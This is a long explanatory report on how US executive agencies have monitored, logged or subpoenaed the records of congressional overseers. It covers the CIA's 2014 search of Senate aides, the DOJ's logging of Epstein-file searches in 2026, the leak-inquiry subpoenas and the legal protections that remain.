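An aide facing criminal charges could have argued that the Constitution protected their work, and a judge would have had to address the argument. But the executive decides whom to prosecute, and it chose not to bring a case.

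The committee could have tried to sue, but it does not appear to have done so, and its reasons are not public. It may have expected judges to avoid a dispute between the other two branches, and it was still trying to get its study published, which came out in December 2014. EPIC sued the CIA in October 2014, but only to obtain the inspector general's report under freedom of information law. The case ended in April 2015, after the CIA published a redacted version.

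### Why was nobody punished?

In March 2014 Brennan denied Feinstein's account and predicted that people alleging spying and hacking "will be proved wrong". Dilanian reports that he apologised to Feinstein and Chambliss in late July, after the inspector general's report. VICE News found that he had drafted a written apology but never signed or sent it. A later letter announced the accountability board and left the apology out. Two Democrats on the committee, Mark Udall and Martin Heinrich, called on him to resign, but the White House said he still had the president's confidence.

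The board recommended no discipline, and the CIA's leaders accepted its recommendation. Bayh called reading the emails "clearly inappropriate" but said it was a mistake made without bad faith.

Nobody was punished mainly because the board's scope was so narrow. The head of the Office of Security had ordered the work that led to the emails, but he was not one of the five. Nor were the senior officials who had heard about the earlier searches and raised no objection. Feinstein says the CIA itself had recommended in June 2013 that accountability boards look more widely. A person familiar with the board's deliberations told The Washington Post that the board had broad access and saw no evidence of misconduct by anyone else. That may be true, but the board published no judgment on the people whose mistake it had criticised.

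The aides were not prosecuted either. The Senate had arranged for its Sergeant at Arms to review their conduct, but there seems to be no public account of the result. Buckley left his post as inspector general at the end of January 2015. The CIA said he had planned his departure for months and that it was unrelated to the dispute.

The CIA also accepted the board's proposals for future shared networks. Each party would sign an agreement at the start covering who owns the network, who monitors it and how to report a security incident. The CIA would review the arrangement every quarter and consult its congressional affairs office when a problem involved Congress. The board also wanted the inspector general to keep fuller records of interviews.

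A signed agreement would prevent another argument about whether the two sides had agreed on anything, but it would not necessarily protect a committee from a search. Bayh said such an agreement should govern access for "any and all purposes, including the enforcement of security procedures". An agency that owns the computers and controls the documents could demand a right to search as a condition of access, and a committee eager to start reading might accept that condition.

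## What can an agency learn when overseers work on its systems?

When overseers read an agency's documents on its computers, the agency may be able to learn what they are investigating from the routine records of their work, without searching the overseers' own files. In February 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi came to an oversight hearing with a list of files that one of her questioners had looked up on Justice Department computers the day before.

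### What a query log gives away

A query log is a computer's record of what each user searched for, opened or printed. If the entries include names and times, anyone with access to the log can work out what a person read and in what order. Security monitoring can also capture the content of messages. On the network the CIA built for Senate aides, it saved enough data for specialists to reconstruct the aides' emails.

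One entry may mean very little. But investigators search for what they already suspect, so a day's entries can show where an inquiry is heading. Suppose a Senate aide is trying to find out whether a weapons programme hid a failed test. The programme's managers could learn a lot from the aide's log:

| What the log shows | What the managers might conclude |
|---|---|
| Searches for one date and one contractor's name | The committee thinks something went wrong that day and that the contractor was involved |
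| The aide opens an obscure file by its exact number, without searching for it | Somebody inside the programme told the aide where to look |
| Repeated searches for a report, with no results | The committee believes the report exists but does not have it |
| The aide prints three pages of a 400-page file | Those pages may come up at a hearing |

The file number could be the most damaging entry because it might lead managers to a source. If only five employees knew about the file, the managers would have a short list of suspects. The other entries would help them prepare witnesses or find a reason to withhold the missing report. The committee would have no similar record of what the managers were reading.

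These conclusions can also be wrong, since an aide may open a file only because it came up in a search. CIA contractors appear to have made this kind of mistake about the Senate aides in 2014. A log can therefore make an innocent aide look suspicious, as well as reveal a committee's plans.

### The "Jayapal Pramila Search History"

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law in November 2025, required the Justice Department to release its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. The department published more than 3 million pages, but some lawmakers thought it had blacked out too much. On 9 February 2026 it began letting members of Congress read less-redacted versions at one of its offices. The members did not need clearances, but like the Senate aides at the CIA, they had to use computers owned by the agency they were questioning.

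The department provided four computers in a small room and gave each member a personal login. Members could not bring phones. Republican representative Nancy Mace said one or two department employees watched members as they worked (Greene, 2026, *'Stop This Spying'*). The department also barred congressional aides from helping.

These limits made each search more revealing. In a letter to Bondi published by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026), three members estimated that checking the redactions on the released pages using four computers would take more than seven years. A member with a few hours had to go straight to the files that seemed most important, and had no time to open dozens of irrelevant ones to disguise that interest.

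Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, read files on Tuesday morning, about 23 hours before Bondi was due to testify to that committee. At the hearing on Wednesday 11 February, photographers captured Bondi holding a page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". The page listed at least eight files by number and briefly described each, according to CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"*. Jayapal confirmed the list was accurate. In an NPR interview carried in KSJD's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal talks about AG Pam Bondi's contentious DOJ oversight hearing* (2026), she said it was the first page of a longer history.

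Jayapal questioned Bondi about two of the listed files as examples of bad redaction. One was an email exchange between Epstein and an Emirati sultan, whose address the department had blacked out. The other was an email headed "Epstein victim list", which the department had published with dozens of names visible. Bondi's staff had most of a day to read both files and draft explanations.

There is little sign that the list improved Bondi's answers. When Jayapal asked her to apologise to Epstein's victims, Bondi criticised her predecessor, Merrick Garland, and said she would not "get in the gutter" for Jayapal's "theatrics". But a more careful witness could have used the list to prepare a detailed reply, or to raise the weakest example before Jayapal did.

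Jayapal suspected that the department had opened the files two days before the hearing to find out what members would ask. She offered no proof, and the department may simply have wanted to answer complaints about access before Bondi testified. Whatever the motive, the log would have been as useful to Bondi.

### Why did Bondi have the list?

The department said it logged every search "to protect against the release of victim information". It did not explain why Bondi had taken a member's searches to a hearing, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches*.

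Bondi gave a fuller account on 29 May, after she had left office, in the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Pamela J. Bondi* (2026). She denied that anyone had spied on members. She said the system recorded everyone who used it because the files contained victims' names and faces. A "lower-level staffer" had given her the printout, she said, and she had intended to discuss it with Jayapal during the questioning to rebut claims that the department had hidden men's names in a particular graphic. Bondi said the redactions protected women and victims.

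A junior employee may have printed the list without being told to. But Bondi's own account supports the members' main complaint. She says she planned to use the printout in an argument with the person whose searches it recorded, which would not have helped the department prevent a leak.

The two sides also disagree about whether members had fair warning. According to the members' letter, the department's invitation of 6 February said it would log the dates and times of their visits but did not mention their searches. Jayapal said in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats want investigation of Bondi's 'spying' on lawmakers' Epstein search history* that she noticed an employee typing her name to log her in, which she took as evidence that the department had intended to look at members' searches from the start. A named login suggests that the system could record searches, but few people would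 infer from it that the Attorney General would receive a summary of them before the questioning.

### The response in Congress

Some Republicans objected too. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a close ally of President Trump, said he did not think it was "appropriate for anybody to be tracking that" but was sure it was "an oversight". Mace said she had used the system and confirmed that the department was tracking every document members searched for, opened and reviewed. She said the tracking included timestamps, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jayapal outraged after Bondi seen with 'burn book'*. Most of the committee's Republicans did not address the issue.

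On 13 February Jayapal and two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, sent Bondi the letter. They wanted the department to stop tracking searches and to meet them by 20 February to agree on a new system. Under their proposal, members would read the files at the Capitol with help from selected aides. They also asked which members the department had tracked, how long it kept the data and how many employees had worked on it. Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"* reported that a department spokesperson responded with the same statement about protecting victims.

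Five weeks later, Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026) complained that the department had still not worked with them on a new system. They also said the department appeared to be recording members' handwritten notes, but did not explain why they thought so. This time they demanded that the department never monitor members' searches or communications "under any circumstances", and asked for a reply by 26 March. The department does not seem to have announced any change in practice since then.

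Raskin had also asked the department's inspector general to investigate. On 23 April the office opened an audit of how the department had complied with the Epstein law. But Blier (2026), who was performing the inspector general's duties, announced the audit in reply to a request made in January, before the search history became known. The audit is meant to cover how the department collected, redacted and released the files, and how it handled problems after publication. The plan does not include the tracking of members, although Blier said the office could add other issues. The office does not seem to have announced a separate inquiry into the tracking.

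### The whistleblower emails of 2014

An agency can obtain overseers' messages even when they use their own computers, if the person they are writing to uses a monitored one. In March 2014 the CIA's security staff told Charles McCullough, the intelligence community's inspector general, that the CIA's counterintelligence staff had obtained emails between one of his officials and congressional staff.

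The official was Dan Meyer, whose job was to hear complaints from intelligence whistleblowers and help protect them from retaliation. The CIA obtained the emails during an internal inquiry prompted by its routine monitoring of government computers. McCullough reported this to the leaders of the two intelligence committees on 28 March.

In his notice, quoted in a Just Security opinion article, McCullough called the monitoring "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence purposes, but worried that it might compromise whistleblowers' confidentiality and have a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to report wrongdoing. An agency may need to monitor its systems for spies, but an employee with a complaint about the CIA has less reason to trust a whistleblowing office if CIA staff can obtain that office's emails.

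The public first learned of the notices in November 2018. Senator Chuck Grassley said he had spent more than four years trying to get them declassified. A new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, released them within two weeks of a new request. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018), Atkinson shared Grassley's concerns about the legal and policy implications and promised to work with Congress and the agencies to protect whistleblowers' confidentiality during monitoring.

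The Just Security article argues that the monitoring was probably illegal, citing a law that cuts off the salary of any official who prevents federal employees from contacting Congress. The argument is weak because the article says the law took effect nine months after McCullough's notice, and because reading an email does not necessarily prevent anyone from sending one.

The published account does not show that the CIA was trying to spy on a committee. But the emails were sensitive, because a message between a whistleblowing official and a Senate aide could reveal who was complaining about an agency and what the aide planned to ask it. The CIA could still have read Meyer's side of the exchange if the aide had used a computer owned by Congress.

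### The Erdman allegation

In May 2026 James Erdman, a senior CIA operations officer, accused the agency of monitoring a different set of investigators. He had served on the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force Gabbard created in April 2025 to carry out the president's orders on declassifying documents and reforming the intelligence agencies. In written testimony to a Senate committee, he said the CIA had illegally monitored the group's computers and phones, its investigations and its contact with whistleblowers. Paul and Johnson (2026), the two senators leading the inquiry, sent the testimony to the CIA's director and warned him not to retaliate.

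Erdman also said members of the group had noticed third parties listening to secure phone calls, including one with a whistleblower, according to NTD's *ODNI Says It's Investigating Allegations CIA Spied on Gabbard Task Force* (2026). CIA spokeswoman Liz Lyons said Erdman was not a whistleblower and called the hearing "dishonest political theater". The agency did not respond to a question about the monitoring.

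Gabbard's office said in mid-May that the intelligence community's inspector general was working with it to establish the facts. On 2 June, Grassley (2026) asked the inspector general to review the allegation, which was still unproven, and reply by 16 June. Even if Erdman is right, his testimony would not show that the CIA monitored Congress, because the group worked for the executive.

### When is logging justified?

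Agencies have good reasons to log what overseers read. If a victim's name from the Epstein files appeared online, the Justice Department could check who had opened the relevant document. Without a log, it might have to question every member who had visited the room. A log can also protect overseers, because it may clear most of a committee's staff without polygraph tests. For classified files, it could also help catch an aide spying for a foreign government who opened documents unrelated to their work.

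Bondi told the House committee that department staff had caught somebody trying to leave the reading room with a list of victims' names. She did not identify the person, and by her account employees watching the room noticed the attempt, so the incident is little evidence of the log's value. The department had itself published victims' names by mistake, which was embarrassing for an agency citing their privacy, but a further leak would have been no less harmful.

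The members' demand for no monitoring at all therefore goes too far. They offered to help keep unauthorised people out of the room, but that would not help anyone trace a leak by someone authorised to enter.

None of these reasons requires the official under questioning to see the log. A security officer can look for unusual copying, or check who opened a leaked file, without telling the head of the agency what a particular legislator has read. Nobody appears to have accused Jayapal of leaking anything, and Bondi had the list about a day after Jayapal's visit.

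The two uses are hard to keep apart while the agency holds the log. An employee with a legitimate reason to look at it can print a page for a colleague preparing for a hearing, or describe its contents. Jayapal found out only because Bondi held the page in front of photographers. If a staffer had briefed Bondi aloud instead, the committee would probably never have known.

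## When may the executive obtain legislators' phone and email records?

Overseers who stay off an agency's computers still leave records with their phone and email companies, and federal prosecutors can often get those records without the overseers knowing. In 2017 and 2018, the Justice Department demanded records of 2 members of Congress and 43 congressional aides to find the source of leaks to The Washington Post. Most of the aides came under suspicion because they had seen secret material as part of their jobs. In the 2002 leak inquiry, the FBI instead asked senators for their own phone logs.

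Investigators mainly wanted communications records, which are data on who contacted whom, when and for how long, without the content of the call or message. What prosecutors must show depends on the type of record, and the standard is the same for a senator as for anyone else:

| What investigators want | How they get it | What they must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers called, times, durations and account details | A grand jury subpoena, which a prosecutor can issue without telling the grand jury | Nothing |
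| The addresses on emails sent and received | A court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
| The text of emails | A search warrant | Probable cause |

A prosecutor can also ask a judge for a nondisclosure order, which bars a phone or internet company from telling a customer that investigators obtained their data. The judge must have reason to believe that telling the customer would cause harm, for example by leading someone to destroy evidence or flee.

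### The leak inquiries of 2017 and 2018

The fullest account of these inquiries is the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Department of Justice’s Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024). In the spring and summer of 2017, CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post published classified information. The department opened four investigations, and in two of them, both about Post articles, it sought records from Congress. It closed all four without charging anyone with a leak.

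The first of the two concerned surveillance of Carter Page, who had advised Trump's 2016 campaign. About 155 people had or might have had access to the information. Investigators began with executive branch employees. They then learned that the department had let at least 6 members of Congress and 22 aides read some of the material that spring. Hours after that, a reporter had asked the FBI to comment on related information. Investigators demanded records for all 22 aides but for none of the members. An FBI agent told the inspector general that the team planned to consider the members only if the aides' records produced no suspect.

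More than 200 people had access to the leaked information at issue in the second investigation. Prosecutors sought the records of 32 aides, including 11 of the 22 from the first investigation. The agency that owned the information had listed 27 of the 32 as having had access. A witness who had worked for Democrats on one of the committees named four more, and prosecutors added the last because that aide's job might have involved handling the material.

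The two members, both Democrats, were on the agency's list. The same witness had also told the FBI that the two might be leaking, but offered no direct evidence that they had leaked this information. Prosecutors issued nearly all the demands that relied on these suspicions before questioning the witness closely. They then found that the witness had little basis for suspecting the members.

Investigators had some reason to look at Congress, because the articles appeared soon after Congress saw the material, while executive branch employees had known the secrets for longer. Investigators had also examined the executive branch thoroughly. In the second investigation and related ones, they reviewed more than 75,000 text messages from FBI phones and interviewed more than 96 current and former officials. But the timing cast suspicion on a group of people who had read the documents, and gave very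 little reason to suspect any one aide.

The demands also covered people who had never seen the secrets. Some phone numbers belonged to the wrong aide or to an aide's spouse. One demand for a member's records returned information about the member's spouse and child.

### When phone records mislead

Investigators looked much more closely at one former senior committee aide. Phone records showed that the aide was in contact with all three reporters who wrote the article, starting immediately before the aide visited the room where Congress could read the material and continuing until shortly after publication. Prosecutors obtained search warrants for the aide's Apple and Google accounts, including the content of messages.

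Investigators interviewed the aide in mid-2020 and decided the aide had probably not leaked anything. Records from the aide's committee phone then confirmed that the aide had been in touch with two of the reporters well before the leak. Records that cover only the weeks around a leak can make anyone who often speaks to journalists look guilty.

Phone records did help investigators in the case of James Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's director of security. In the first inquiry, they showed that he had been in frequent contact with a national security journalist. In October 2018 he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information, and the inspector general did not count him among the 43 aides.

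### Forty secrecy orders

The department obtained 40 nondisclosure orders for these demands and renewed most of them at least once. Some lasted up to four years. The applications used general language instead of facts about the case. One standard claim, which DOJ OIG quoted in announcing its findings, was that suspects might learn of the investigation and "be likely to flee from prosecution".

The applications also did not tell judges that the accounts belonged to members of Congress or their aides. A judge who did not know this had no reason to ask whether the secrecy would harm Congress. In August 2021 prosecutors applied to renew an order with the same standard language. By then the press had reported the seizures, and the department had concluded that the former senior aide was probably not the source.

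### Was this retaliation?

DOJ OIG found no evidence that the career prosecutors acted out of retaliation or political bias. Of the 43 aides, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 for Republicans and 2 in nonpartisan jobs. Both members were Democrats, but the department sought a Republican senator's records the same month in the separate Wolfe investigation.

The inspector general learned less about the prosecutors' superiors than about the prosecutors. Former Attorney General William Barr and former Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein declined interviews, and the inspector general had no power to compel them. One supervisor remembered a "command signal" from above to seek records for everyone on the list. Others did not clearly remember the decision. The inspector general could not establish whether any supervisor had approved the demands for the two members' records, and department policy did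 not require approval.

The inspector general warned that seeking legislators' records "risks chilling Congress's ability to conduct oversight" when the only basis is that someone had access to the information shortly before it leaked. An aide who reads a secret file to check an agency's work then becomes a suspect for reading it. The records can also identify a whistleblower, even without the content of any message.

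Department policy required prosecutors to try other reasonable sources before demanding a reporter's records, but it had no such rule for Congress. Prosecutors therefore sought the records of legislators and their aides about three years before they sought the reporters' records.

The inspector general recommended that the department consider three changes: requiring advance notice to senior officials, telling judges when a secrecy order concerns Congress, and making prosecutors try other sources first. The department agreed with the recommendations and has made several changes:

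- Since November 2023, prosecutors have needed approval from their U.S. attorney and the Public Integrity Section, the department's anti-corruption unit, before demanding a member's records from a company, or an aide's if they relate to the aide's duties.
- Since September 2024, they have also had to report to the attorney general and the deputy attorney general before making such a demand.
- If a secrecy order would delay notice to a member, an aide or a congressional office, they must tell the judge.

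When the inspector general's report came out, the department had not adopted a rule requiring prosecutors to try other sources first. The changes it made are internal policies, so a later attorney general can drop them without asking Congress. Early notice to senior officials makes a careless seizure less likely, but it also tells political appointees about an investigation of their critics before the investigation has produced any evidence.

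### The Arctic Frost subpoenas

In October 2025 Republican senators released an FBI document about Arctic Frost, an investigation into efforts to overturn the 2020 election. It showed that in 2023 investigators obtained phone records of eight Republican senators and one House member for the days around the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The records listed numbers and call lengths but not what anyone said, according to CBS News' *Most GOP senators whose phone records were searched won't seek damages*.

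Lawyers for Jack Smith, the special counsel who led the investigation, called his actions "entirely lawful, proper and consistent with established Department of Justice policy". A House member who supported changing the law on secrecy orders defended him more fully in a speech (Congressional Record, 2026). The member said that President Trump and his allies had phoned members of Congress to persuade them not to certify the election, and that Smith wanted call records for members known to have been in contact with the White House. According to the speech, the request covered four days and the Public Integrity Section had approved it.

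The same speaker justified the secrecy orders by citing Trump's habit of pressuring witnesses, and quoted a threatening post from August 2023. The post appears to have come after the subpoenas, so it could not have been a reason for them, although Smith may have had earlier examples in mind.

Representative Fitzgerald's office (2026), in *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives*, called the subpoenas unconstitutional and "a gross abuse of power". It also criticised Smith's team for withholding information from the judge. The department adopted its rule on telling judges that an order concerns Congress only in September 2024, more than a year after the subpoenas.

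Smith chose these legislators because he was tracing particular calls that could be evidence of a crime. Prosecutors had a less specific reason for choosing most of the aides in the leak inquiries, who had only read a document. But the calls Smith traced came while members were deciding whether to certify an election, so the records he obtained may have revealed more than the aides' records did about how legislators reached a decision.

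### Can senators still sue for $500,000?

Congress has repealed a provision that required phone and internet companies to notify the Senate when investigators sought senators' data. The provision was part of the bill that ended a government shutdown on 12 November 2025. A court could delay the notice only if the senator was the target of a criminal investigation, CBS News reported. The provision also let senators sue for $500,000 for each violation, going back to 2022.

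John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said the Justice Department had violated the separation of powers and that Congress needed to respond, according to PBS News' *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government*. The size of the payment was meant to deter future seizures. But the Senate wrote the law to cover only senators, and because it was retroactive, some of its own members would have been among the first to benefit. Five of the eight senators said they did not plan to seek damages, but Lindsey Graham said he would "definitely" sue.

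House Speaker Mike Johnson called the provision "way out of line", and on 19 November the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Clash Over Law That Could Net Senators Millions* (2025). Senate Republicans did not commit to taking up the bill. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to a spending package that the Senate needed to pass, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Sen. Graham Receives Concessions After ‘Hold’ on Senate’s Funding Deal* reported that Graham held up the funding deal and proposed an amendment to keep parts of the law.

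The repeal became law on 3 February 2026. According to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms*, it removed the whole provision, including the new duty to notify the Senate. Martin Heinrich, the Democratic senator who sponsored the repeal, had objected to the payments as a "cash grab", in the words of *Heinrich’s Repeal of the ‘Arctic Frost’ Provision Signed into Law*. The notification duty could have worked as a safeguard without any payments.

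### What protection does the Senate still have?

An older law, from December 2020, is still in force. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms*, no court order can stop a company that serves a Senate office from telling the office about a legal demand for the office's data. The law covers data about communications as well as their content. If the office or the company promptly objects, a court must cancel or change a demand that would make the company disclose the data.

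This strongly protects an office that finds out in time, but the 2020 law only permits companies to give notice and does not require it. The Senate Sergeant at Arms tried to fill that gap by adding a notice requirement to the Senate's contracts with phone carriers.

In May 2025 Senator Wyden's office (2025) told other senators that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile had never set up systems to give the notice their contracts required. One confirmed that it had given Senate data to law enforcement without telling the Senate. All three said they had begun giving notice after Wyden's staff investigated.

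The contracts cover only phones that the Senate pays for. Senators commonly use campaign phones for official business, which Senate rules allow, and many also use personal phones. T-Mobile agreed to give notice for those lines if the Sergeant at Arms identifies them, but AT&T and Verizon did not. Wyden suggested that colleagues consider switching to a carrier that would notify them. An aide who uses a personal phone on an ordinary contract may have no more protection than any other customer.

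The 2020 law does not cover the House. The NDO Fairness Act, a bill that would change the rules on secrecy orders for everyone, would give House members some protection. It would limit each order to 90 days, with renewals if the need continued. Current law sets no time limit, and the department's three-year limit is voluntary. The bill would also require prosecutors to explain why secrecy was necessary and judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

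The House passed the bill on 31 August 2026. FastDemocracy's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2025) lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 September as the latest action. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would not have prevented the 2017 demands, because it changes how long investigators can keep a seizure secret but not their power to seize records. But prosecutors would have found it much harder to keep some of those demands secret for four years.

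### What does the Speech or Debate Clause protect?

The Speech or Debate Clause protects legislative acts, which include votes, speeches, committee hearings, and work that is an essential part of them. Talking to a reporter or arranging a private publication is generally not a legislative act.

The clause can also protect aides. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A grand jury investigating the leak then summoned his aide Leonard Rodberg. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court decided that the clause protects an aide's work if it would protect the same work done by the member. The Court reasoned that members could not do their jobs without help, and that questioning their aides would be a way around the clause.

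Rodberg therefore did not have to answer questions about the hearing or how he had helped Gravel prepare for it. But the grand jury could ask about plans to have a private company publish the papers. It could also ask where Gravel got them, as long as the questions did not concern a legislative act. This leaves investigators considerable room to trace a leak through a senator's office.

In May 2006 the FBI searched the office of William Jefferson, a congressman suspected of taking bribes. Agents took papers and copied computer files. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2007 that the Speech or Debate Clause prevents the executive from forcing members to disclose legislative material during a criminal investigation. The court said Jefferson should have had a chance to identify protected papers before agents read them. It did not make the FBI return everything, and a jury later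 convicted Jefferson.

Other federal appeals courts disagree with that ruling. In 2011 the appeals court in San Francisco held that the clause limits how prosecutors use legislative material but does not give members a general right to keep it from investigators. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

Records held by a phone company fall largely outside either version of the protection. A subpoena to the company does not question the legislator or search an office, and a list of numbers rarely shows whether a call was about legislation. In a 1978 case about a congressman's phone records, the appeals court in Philadelphia let him claim protection for particular calls that were legislative acts. But a legislator who does not know about a subpoena cannot make that claim, so a nondisclosure order can make the privilege useless when it is needed. The Fourth Amendment offers little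 protection because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial.

Courts could still extend the protection. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington ruled that Scott Perry, a Republican congressman whose phone investigators had seized in the election inquiry, was protected in his discussions with other members about their votes. It declined to hold that conversations with people outside Congress are never protected. A senator whose records Smith obtained could argue that a list of calls from the days around a vote also reveals legislative acts. No court seems to have decided that question.

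### Interception by intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can also intercept legislators' communications without a prosecutor asking for their records. Between 1967 and 1973 the NSA kept a watch list of Americans and searched intercepted international communications for their names. An internal NSA history, declassified more fully in 2013, revealed that the list had included Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker. Church led the Senate investigation that exposed the watch list in 1975.

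More recent cases mostly involve legislators who spoke to foreigners under surveillance. In 2009 Congressional Quarterly reported that an NSA wiretap had recorded Jane Harman a few years earlier, when she was the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee. She allegedly discussed helping two pro-Israel lobbyists who faced prosecution, in return for support in becoming the committee's chair. She denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors did not charge her. In 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that NSA surveillance of Israeli leaders had also picked up private conversations with members of Congress during the debate over the Iran nuclear deal.

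An agency may have a good reason to monitor a foreign official's calls, and it cannot always predict when a legislator will call that official. But the executive may learn from such a call how an overseer plans to vote or what could embarrass them.

Agencies usually leave legislators' names out of the reports they share. Under rules that date from the early 1990s and cover both members and aides, an official who wants to know a name generally needs approval from the Director of National Intelligence or someone the director has chosen, and congressional leaders should receive notice. The final decision still belongs to the executive, in the same office whose director revoked congressional aides' clearances in August 2025.

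Officials can also search for a legislator in messages the government has already collected. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person, and some of those communications are with Americans. In 2023 Darin LaHood, a Republican on the House intelligence committee, said the FBI had wrongly searched this material for his name.

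Congress tightened the rules in 2024. The FBI's deputy director must now approve a search for an elected official. When the bureau searches for a member of Congress, it must tell congressional leaders and usually the member. It also generally needs the member's consent if the search is for a briefing to warn them about a foreign threat. Congressional aides do not appear to have the same protection.

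These limits depend on a temporary law that was due to expire on 12 June 2026. A week earlier, the Senate voted 47 to 52 against moving ahead with an extension, amid concern about Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, as Director of National Intelligence (Cappelletti, *Senate blocks extending key surveillance program following backlash over Trump pick*, 2026). Seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The limits on searching for legislators may have changed since then.

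## Does this leverage weaken oversight?

Nobody seems to have measured how vetting, monitoring or the threat of prosecution affects the people who oversee secret programmes in the United States. In the best-known cases, overseers continued their work after an agency pressured them, though their staff suffered some harm. Studies of other groups suggest some people become more cautious when they know someone powerful is watching.

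### What overseers did next

The CIA's 2014 search and crimes report did not stop the Senate's interrogation study. On 3 April, three weeks after Feinstein's speech, the committee voted 11 to 3 to release a public version, and it published a summary of more than 500 pages that December. The pressure may even have helped the committee, according to *'A constitutional crisis': the CIA turns on the Senate* (Ackerman, 2016), which is based partly on interviews with Daniel Jones, the study's main author. A former Senate aide said the dispute made Harry Reid, then the majority leader, more determined to defend Feinstein. Reid told President Obama, "I wish you could hear yourself," when Obama phoned him to defend the CIA.

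But the pressure did affect what Jones was willing to do. When Brennan told the committee's leaders about the search, he said the aides had to be "disciplined", which Jones took as a demand to fire him. Republican senators wanted Jones to testify about the episode, and he was eager to. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a former prosecutor, warned that if Jones consulted a lawyer or invoked his right against self-incrimination, the study's opponents could use that against him. Jones had no family to support, but several of his colleagues had spouses, children and careers to protect, and he decided not to testify.

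Feinstein also offered to suspend her aides' access to the CIA's network while she and Brennan settled the dispute. The aides had already written the study, so losing access would have done far less damage than in 2010, when they were still reading. Jones had expected the crimes report to look like obvious retaliation and discredit the CIA. Instead, according to Ackerman, the exchange of accusations overshadowed the study while it awaited a vote, and Jones later called the move "pretty astute".

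The 2002 leak investigation had a smaller but more direct effect. A former senior intelligence official told The Christian Science Monitor that the investigation had already delayed the committees' inquiry into the September 11 attacks.

In February 2026, legislators of both parties protested Bondi's list of Jayapal's searches, although some senior Republicans were unconvinced, according to Courthouse News' *GOP leaders split on Bondi’s use of lawmaker Epstein files search history*. House Democrats were still pursuing the Epstein files in November, when they sent a letter accusing Todd Blanche, by then the attorney general, of obstructing oversight. The Justice Department called the letter shameful, according to Raw Story's *'Shameful': DOJ lashes out after Todd Blanche accused of Epstein cover-up* (2026).

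The monitoring did not silence these Democrats. But they were elected members with no clearance to lose, and they had political reasons to keep fighting. The department had barred their aides from helping, so the case provides no evidence of how monitoring affects people whose jobs depend on a clearance.

### What members and former staff say

Legislators have mostly warned about what this pressure could do, rather than described inquiries they abandoned because of it. According to The Intercept (2014), Feinstein told the Senate that its response to the CIA's search would show whether the committee could be effective "or whether our work can be thwarted by those we oversee". Reid wrote to the attorney general that the CIA had apparently tried to intimidate its overseers. In their first protest to Bondi, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) quoted an appeals court as saying that what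 Congress is looking at gives "clues as to what Congress is doing".

These speakers were all in a dispute with the agency they were criticising, so they had reason to emphasise the danger. The Justice Department's inspector general had less of a stake, but he also warned in 2024 that seizing aides' records could deter oversight. The lack of confessions is little evidence that nobody has backed down, because a senator who admitted it would look weak and an aide who did might struggle to find another committee job.

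In *Whistleblowers*, Eddington (2018), a former adviser to a House member, instead blames weak oversight mainly on legislators' failure to use the powers they have. After the CIA obtained emails between congressional staff and Dan Meyer, the intelligence community's whistleblowing official, Eddington thought senators should have pursued the officials responsible. Meyer lost his job in March 2018, a few months after filing his own whistleblower complaint. His dismissal could discourage other employees from approaching Congress, although Eddington does not show that the monitoring led to it.

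If Eddington is right, some inquiries fade because legislators lose interest rather than because they are afraid, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

### Why is public defiance weak evidence?

The public usually learns about pressure on a committee because somebody resists it. A chair who gives in and drops a line of questioning has no reason to announce it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent determined overseers. Agencies may also push back hardest against the most threatening inquiries, whose leaders are the least likely to give up.

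Suppose a whistleblower tells a House member about a particular Epstein file. The member knows that the Justice Department logs searches, so to protect the source, the member doesn't open the file. The log contains no entry for it, and nobody at the next hearing notices that the member didn't ask about it. Raskin and colleagues also complained that members had to take notes on loose sheets supplied by the department. A member who suspected that the department was recording those notes might not write down the most important ones.

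*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) found that people can change their behaviour in this way even while they appear to resist pressure. In this case, legislators applied the pressure. In 2003 Republican members of Congress questioned the value of several federally funded studies, mostly of sexual behaviour. A congressional aide then accidentally sent the National Institutes of Health a much longer list, naming 157 researchers. The agency reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

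Kempner surveyed the researchers about three years later, and 82 of 162 replied. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and 24% said they had dropped studies or reframed them to make them less sensitive. Some researchers said the attack had made them more committed to their work, but they censored themselves too.

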